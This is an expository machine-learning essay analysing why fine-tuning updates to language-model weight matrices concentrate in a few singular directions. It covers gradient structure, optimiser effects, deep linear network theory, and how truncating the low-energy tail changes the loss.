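Training changes a weight matrix by following the gradient of the loss, which gives the slope of the loss for each weight. Suppose a layer turns the input x into h = Wx, and let δ be the error vector, whose entries are the slopes of the loss with respect to the entries of h. A small change dW alters the output by dW x and the loss by δᵀ dW x. The slope for the weight in row i and column j is therefore δᵢxⱼ, so

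gradient for one token = δxᵀ.

Such a product of two vectors, called an outer product, has one output direction and one input direction, so its rank is one. The derivation is exact and holds for every weight matrix in a transformer.

Ye and colleagues give this derivation for reinforcement learning, where the training method also multiplies each token's gradient by a number that depends on the reward. They take it as evidence that a single component dominates. The derivation is not enough to show this, because any matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices. The formula also holds for supervised fine-tuning, where the top component dominates much less.

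Adding up many tokens gives a concentrated gradient only if the tokens share directions. The energy of the sum over a batch is

the sum over all pairs of tokens i and j of (δᵢ·δⱼ)(xᵢ·xⱼ),

so two tokens reinforce each other when their inputs are similar and their errors are too. Take two tokens whose inputs are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and let their error vectors be the same two vectors. The sum of their gradients is

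```
1.64  0.48
0.48  0.36
```

with singular values 1.8 and 0.2. The top component has 98.8% of the energy, although the vectors have a cosine similarity of only 0.8. With perpendicular inputs and perpendicular errors, both singular values would be 1 and the top component would have half the energy.

One source of shared directions is the average. For any batch,

average of δxᵀ = (average δ)(average x)ᵀ + covariance of δ and x.

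The first term has rank one and is large when the layer's inputs have much in common and the errors tend to point in the same direction. The second term measures how the errors depend on the inputs, and it can have any rank.

The number of tokens also limits the rank of a batch gradient, but the limit rarely matters. A training step in Altaf's Qwen runs covered up to 8,192 tokens, while the matrices have at most 896 components. Any concentration of the gradient's energy in a few directions therefore has to come from similarity between tokens. Abbasi and colleagues computed gradients over 8,192 tokens in three layers of a lightly compressed LLaMA-2-7B, and found that the gradients needed few components compared with the weights to reach 95% of the energy. This supports the idea that an update inherits strong directions from its gradients, which Altaf mentions as a possible mechanism but does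 not test.

### What builds up over a training run

Changes in the same direction at every step add up in proportion to the number of steps, T. Independent random changes partly cancel, so their sum grows in proportion to √T. Suppose each step adds a fixed component of strength 0.2 and an independent random 4,096 by 4,096 matrix whose strongest component has strength 2. After 10,000 steps, the fixed component has grown to 2,000, while the strongest component of the random sum is only about 200.

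| Steps | Fixed component | Strongest random component | Fixed component's energy share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.001% |
| 100 | 20 | 20 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 63 | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 200 | 8.9% |

After 1,000 steps, the fixed component is three times as strong as the strongest noise component, but 99% of the energy is outside it. The result looks much like a real update, with a strong leading component and a long tail of weaker ones.

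The model also implies that longer training should concentrate an update further, but the measurements show the opposite. Altaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on Python files for 680 steps and, in a separate run, for 1,820. The Frobenius norm of the whole update was 6.3 in the shorter run and 10.1 in the longer one, close to the 10.3 that growth with √T would give and well below the 16.9 from growth with T. On SmolLM2-360M, 2.5 times as many steps raised the norm from 8.8 to 14.6, where √T growth would give 13.9. In both language models, the longer run's update had a higher stable rank, so it was less concentrated. Together, the norms and stable ranks suggest that the strongest component grew only about 1.5-fold in each case, far less than it would have under a constant push.

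The longer runs also used more training text, so the number of steps may not be the only cause. Plausibly, the gradient in the dominant direction shrinks once the model has corrected the error that produced it, while later steps add changes in other directions. In reinforcement learning, the top component's share of the update grows early in training, which is consistent with the first part of this explanation.

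Steps that share directions may produce a concentrated update even if their signs differ. If each of T steps adds either uvᵀ or −uvᵀ at random, the sum grows like noise, typically reaching a strength of about √T, but its rank is still one.

Altaf's preference-tuning control fits this possibility well. Swapping half the labels barely changed the spectrum, and the directions stayed similar. The 16 strongest output directions of the ordinary update had an overlap of 0.27 with those of the swapped update and 0.28 with those of a second ordinary run, while random directions would give 0.02 to 0.04. Cosine similarity between whole updates, which depends on sign where overlap does not, was 0.040 between the ordinary and swapped updates and 0.084 between the two ordinary ones. The texts and the base model apparently determine many of the strong directions, and the labels mainly affect which way the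 weights move along them. This is still a conjecture because it rests on one swapped run on one model.

### What theory has proved

The strongest theorem on this subject concerns deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several weight matrices in turn, with no nonlinear steps between them:

output = W_L … W₂W₁x.

Yaras, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks*, proved that gradient descent changes such a network mainly within a small part of each matrix. Their main case assumes that

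- all the matrices are d by d;
- the training inputs are whitened, meaning that they vary equally in every direction and without correlations;
- each matrix starts as ε times an orthogonal matrix, so all of its singular values equal ε;
- training minimises squared error by plain gradient descent;
- the matrix of correlations between inputs and correct outputs has rank r, with 2r smaller than d.

Each weight matrix then keeps the same form throughout training, in coordinates that never change:

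```
2r by 2r block      0
0                   ρ × identity
```

All the learning specific to the task happens in the first block. The other d − 2r singular values stay equal to one another, and their common value ρ starts at ε and follows

ρ(t) = ρ(t−1) × (1 − ηλ − ηρ(t−1)^(2(L−1))),

where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay, a setting that shrinks all the weights a little at each step. With three layers, ε = 0.1, η = 0.1 and no weight decay, ρ falls by only about 1% in 1,000 steps. The update can still have full rank, but its tail is tiny and flat.

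Balzano and colleagues explain where the number 2r comes from. At the first step, the gradient for a matrix W is a multiple of W minus a matrix A of rank r that depends on the target. If W maps an input direction v to an output direction u, and Av = 0 and Aᵀu = 0, the step changes neither direction and only rescales W along them. Each condition excludes at most r of the d dimensions, which leaves at least d − 2r directions that training only rescales. In an example with 30 by 30 matrices and a target of rank 3, six singular values changed noticeably and the other 24 hardly changed.

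Fine-tuning a transformer breaks nearly every assumption of the theorem. Transformers contain attention and nonlinear steps, AdamW replaces plain gradient descent, and pretrained weights have very unequal singular values. Yaras and colleagues expect the result to extend to optimisers such as Adam but do not prove it. The theorem also assumes that the target has low rank, so it shows how a low-rank target leads to a low-rank update but not why the target for conversation or mathematics should have low rank.

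A second version of the theorem covers targets with only r outputs, such as the scores for r classes, and again limits learning to 2r directions in every layer except the last. Applied loosely to MNLI, which has three labels, the theorem would give six directions per matrix. Keeping eight in RoBERTa-Large still lowered accuracy by 6.4 points, so the estimate does not hold for that model.

Experiments show a similar pattern in nonlinear networks, which the theory doesn't cover. Balzano and colleagues plotted the change in the second-to-last layer of a small feed-forward network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer during training. In each, a small fraction of the singular values grew while the rest stayed small. All three networks started from random weights and learned to sort images into ten classes, a much simpler setting than fine-tuning a language model.

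Balzano and colleagues also work through a simpler result for linear regression. Gradient descent can only add multiples of the training inputs to the weights, so N inputs confine the change to at most N dimensions. For one linear layer with many outputs, this means the update's rank is at most N. This bound restricts the rank when there are 50 examples, but not when there are 1.75 million tokens and only 896 dimensions.

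### The optimiser's part in the spectrum

An optimiser turns gradients into changes to the weights, and it can alter their spectrum on the way. AdamW divides each entry of the averaged gradient by a running estimate of that entry's usual size. On the first step this leaves only the signs, apart from the learning rate:

```
gradient        after Adam's scaling
4   1           1   1
1  −0.1         1  −1
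```

The top component of the gradient has 99.4% of the energy. After the scaling, both singular values are √2, so each component has half the energy. Small entries with their own pattern therefore become part of the tail, though averaging over later steps reduces this effect. A gradient that is a single outer product stays rank one because its signs also form an outer product.

Muon, a newer optimiser, goes further and makes all the singular values of each step equal while keeping the directions. According to *Spectrally Targeted Muon* (2026), AdamW has to build up a matrix from many low-rank steps, whereas Muon can build a full-rank matrix in one. The effect on rank over a whole run depends on the data. *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026) reports that, in a small language model trained on Shakespeare, Muon preserved the stable rank and AdamW greatly reduced it. In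 a small image classifier, AdamW did not reduce the rank and outperformed Muon.

Both papers studied training from scratch. *Approximate Muon with low-rank adapters* (2026) is more relevant because it plots the spectrum of the weight change itself for several LoRA optimisers. Its method, which approximates a Muon step on the whole product BA, gave a flatter spectrum than applying Muon to each thin factor separately, but these runs were also pretraining. Fine-tuning with Muon seems likely to produce updates with flatter spectra than AdamW does, which would lose more energy when truncated to a given rank, but these experiments don't establish this.

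The learning rate doesn't change the relative sizes of a single step's singular values, since it multiplies them all by the same number. It can still change the spectrum of the total update over a run, because larger steps lead to different weights and so to different gradients. The experiments described earlier show that a higher rate makes reinforcement-learning updates less sparse and gives LoRA adapters more intruder dimensions. Neither sparsity nor the number of intruder dimensions measures how the energy of a fully trained update is divided among its components.

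### The claim that tasks need few dimensions

A popular explanation is that updates are concentrated because a new task requires only a few new directions. Si, Yang and colleagues (2025) give a version of it in *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation*. They fully fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B on 170,000 commonsense questions and compared the weight matrices before and after. The largest singular values had grown, while the others had barely changed. The singular vectors with the largest values were nearly perpendicular to those in the same positions before training, but the weaker ones remained similar. They conclude that task knowledge enters through a low-dimensional subspace.

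Their comparison uses the whole weights rather than the update, and it doesn't include a random update of equal size for reference. Matching vectors by position also counts two directions as new when they have only swapped places. Shuttleworth and colleagues compared each fine-tuned vector with all the base vectors and found that full fine-tuning changed the strong directions only slightly.

There is better evidence that a few directions are enough for many tasks. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) trained Qwen3 and Llama models on four companies' datasets. Full fine-tuning's loss was never higher than LoRA's in 72 matched comparisons, but rank-64 LoRA typically achieved 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement. Raising the rank further hardly helped, and lowering it to 32 raised the loss by at most 0.003.

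The fact that a small update would be enough does not explain why unrestricted training would find one. The work on intrinsic dimension had already shown that an update can be specified by a few hundred numbers and still have full rank.

The control experiments weaken the explanation further. The update trained on half-swapped preferences was as concentrated as the ordinary one, so a low-dimensional preference can't have caused the concentration. The evidence from shuffled Wikipedia text is more ambiguous. Word frequencies are simple to learn, so a concentrated update could be consistent with the explanation. However, the model fitted this text poorly, with an average training loss of 5.4, compared with 2.2 for ordinary Wikipedia text.

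The formula for the average gradient suggests another reason for the shuffled-text result. When earlier words are little help in predicting the next one, the errors may depend less on the layer's inputs. The covariance term would then shrink, leaving mostly the rank-one product of averages. Altaf does not explain the result, and this explanation is also untested. Computing both terms on shuffled and ordinary text could test it.

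### A subspace shared between models

In *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) propose more broadly that networks with the same architecture end up using much the same few directions in each layer, whatever their training data or starting weights. They examined more than 1,200 models, including 500 LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B, about 500 vision transformers and 50 versions of LLaMA3-8B. For each layer, they stacked the matrices from all the models, subtracted a mean and used the SVD to find the directions that the models share.

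For the LoRA adapters, most of the information in every layer was in 16 or fewer directions. Adapters rebuilt from the shared directions still worked, even those not used to find the directions. Adapters rebuilt from the leftover directions did much worse. Five vision transformers from outside the collection averaged 91.3% accuracy with their own weights and 87.8% after projection onto 16 shared directions.

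The shared directions could also be reused for new training. Learning only how much of each direction to use meant training 10,000 numbers instead of 86 million. This gave 90.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of everyday images, compared with 92.8% for full training. The gap was larger on flowers, at 90.1% compared with 98.8%.

This claim is about many models, so a low rank in one update would not establish it. *Pin Once, Swap Light* (2026) reports near-zero cosine similarity between LoRA updates trained independently on two sets of mathematics word problems. The result rules out nearly identical updates, but not a shared subspace. For example, the matrices uv₁ᵀ and uv₂ᵀ share an output direction, but their cosine similarity is zero if v₁ and v₂ are perpendicular. Altaf's overlaps are harder to reconcile with a strong form of universality, because full updates trained on different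 data shared only a small part of their strongest output directions.

The evidence from whole weights is also complicated by the fact that the 50 LLaMA models are fine-tuned from one base model. Kaushik and colleagues subtract a mean for each feature, which does not remove the base matrix. Models that differ from the same base by a few percent would have similar directions whatever their updates looked like. LoRA adapters avoid this problem because they contain only the update.

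Kaushik and colleagues also prove that the method finds the subspace shared by the tasks if there is one and enough well-trained models are available. They state that the theorem does not imply that a low-rank shared subspace exists. They leave the cause of such a subspace open, but suggest architecture and gradient descent's preference for smooth functions as possible factors.

### What removing the tail does to the loss

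Even a complete explanation of the strong components would leave open why the rest matter so little in some models. Let W now stand for the fine-tuned weights and E for the tail, so that truncation replaces W with W − E. For a small enough E,

L(W − E) ≈ L(W) − G·E + ½ E·HE.

G is the gradient of the loss L at the fine-tuned weights. H holds the curvatures, which measure how fast the gradient changes. The dot means multiplying two matrices entry by entry and summing the products. This is the standard second-order approximation from calculus, and its error shrinks faster than the square of E's size.

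If training has reached a minimum of the loss being measured, G is zero and only the curvature term remains. Averaging squared gradients, as in Fisher weighting, gives a useful estimate of that term. Because one token's gradient is δxᵀ,

E·HE ≈ average over tokens of (δᵀEx)²,

and writing the tail as a sum of components gives

δᵀEx = σₖ₊₁(δ·uₖ₊₁)(vₖ₊₁·x) + σₖ₊₂(δ·uₖ₊₂)(vₖ₊₂·x) + ….

A tail component therefore contributes little if its singular value is small, if the layer's inputs rarely have a large component along v, or if the loss hardly depends on the output along u. Contributions from different components can also cancel each other.

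AdamW can put some of an update's energy in directions perpendicular to every input. Suppose a layer receives only the input (2, 1), with the error vector (1, 1). The gradient has two identical rows of (2, 1), and Adam's first step turns them into rows of (1, 1). A tenth of that step's energy lies along (1, −2), which is perpendicular to the input, so removing that part doesn't change the layer's output. If much of a real update's tail arose this way, the tail could contain most of the energy and still have little effect, but it is a conjecture that real tails do.

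The same products show why strong components should usually matter more. For a direction pair u and v, let p = (δ·u)(v·x) for each token. The average of p is the slope of the loss along that pair, and the average of p² estimates the curvature there. The average of p² is never smaller than the square of the average of p, so a consistently steep slope along a pair implies substantial curvature, at least while the slope stays steep.

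A small average push does not imply low curvature. If p is 1 for half the tokens and −1 for the others, the average push is zero but the curvature estimate is 1. Training may give such a pair only a weak component, even though an error there would raise the loss substantially. A component can be weak because the model hardly uses its directions or because the pushes from different tokens cancel, and its singular value does not distinguish the two.

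*Spectral Allocation* (2026) found that transformers have uneven curvature. During pretraining, the best step size for lowering the loss differed greatly between singular directions, and the overall pattern was the same under Muon and AdamW. O'Neill and colleagues found that fine-tuning with Muon reached a flatter minimum than AdamW on all four of their datasets. With lower curvature, removing a tail of a given size would raise the loss less, but Muon may also produce a larger tail, so the net effect on truncation is unclear.

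Compressing whole weights allows a more direct comparison between a component's singular value and its effect on the loss. Abbasi and colleagues removed components from LLaMA-7B until 60% of the original parameter count remained. Removing those with the smallest singular values across all the matrices, after adjusting for each layer's inputs, gave a perplexity of 32,750, while their gradient-based selection gave 11.4. Updates are smaller than whole weights and usually tolerate truncation better, but the result shows that ranking components from different layers by singular value can fail badly.

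The first-order term in the expansion also matters. When Abbasi and colleagues replaced their gradient-based estimate with one based on Fisher curvature, perplexity rose slightly, from 11.4 to 12.0. The gradient G can be nonzero on text outside the training data, which could explain why truncation improved Dolly's scores and made classifiers rely less on shortcuts.

### Random updates, long answers and cancellation

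Comparing the real tail with a random update tests whether the tail lies in unusually harmless directions. When Altaf added a random update to the instruct version of Qwen3-0.6B, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 64.5% to 11.9%, whereas removing a tail with most of the real update's energy lowered it by only 4.2 points. The two tests used different sampling and the random change was somewhat larger, but the gap is still good evidence that the model is much less sensitive to changes along the tail than along random directions.

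Sensitivity also depends on the text. Altaf found that a random update raised the base model's perplexity on Wikipedia from 18.1 to 33.1, while the real update raised it to 50.1. These are increases of 0.60 and 1.02 in loss per token. The real update hurt prediction of Wikipedia more than the random one did, but was far better for solving word problems. The expansion has to use the loss on the task itself, because a tail that looks harmless on general text may still matter for mathematics.

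The curvature term grows with the square of the tail's size, which helps to explain why reasoning models lose more accuracy. A typical update matrix in the Qwen vision-language model was about ten times as large as one in the Qwen coding model. With the same spectrum and curvature, removing its tail would raise the loss about 100 times as much, though the approximation may no longer hold at that size. Errors also accumulate over the many tokens of a long answer, so a rise in loss that has no noticeable effect on a classifier can still seriously harm a written solution.

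Neither size nor length explains why some truncated models scored below their base models. If every component contributed separately, discarding only the tail could never cost more than discarding the whole update. Let S be the part that truncation keeps. In the second-order approximation, with G equal to zero, truncation is worse than returning to the base model when

S·HE < −½ S·HS.

This means the strong components and the tail must partly cancel each other's effect on the loss. Suppose the strong components raise the score of some wrong answer by 3 and the tail lowers it by 2, so the full update raises it by 1. Truncating the tail leaves the score 2 higher than under the full update, while the base model's score is only 1 lower.

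The preference-tuned LoRA models behaved this way: their weaker components had almost no effect alone but were essential when combined with the strong ones. It is unknown whether the same happened in the 14-billion-weight DeepSeek model, which scored below its base model on MATH-500 after truncation. Measuring its loss on correct solutions with each part of the update alone, and then with both, would show how much the two parts depend on each other.
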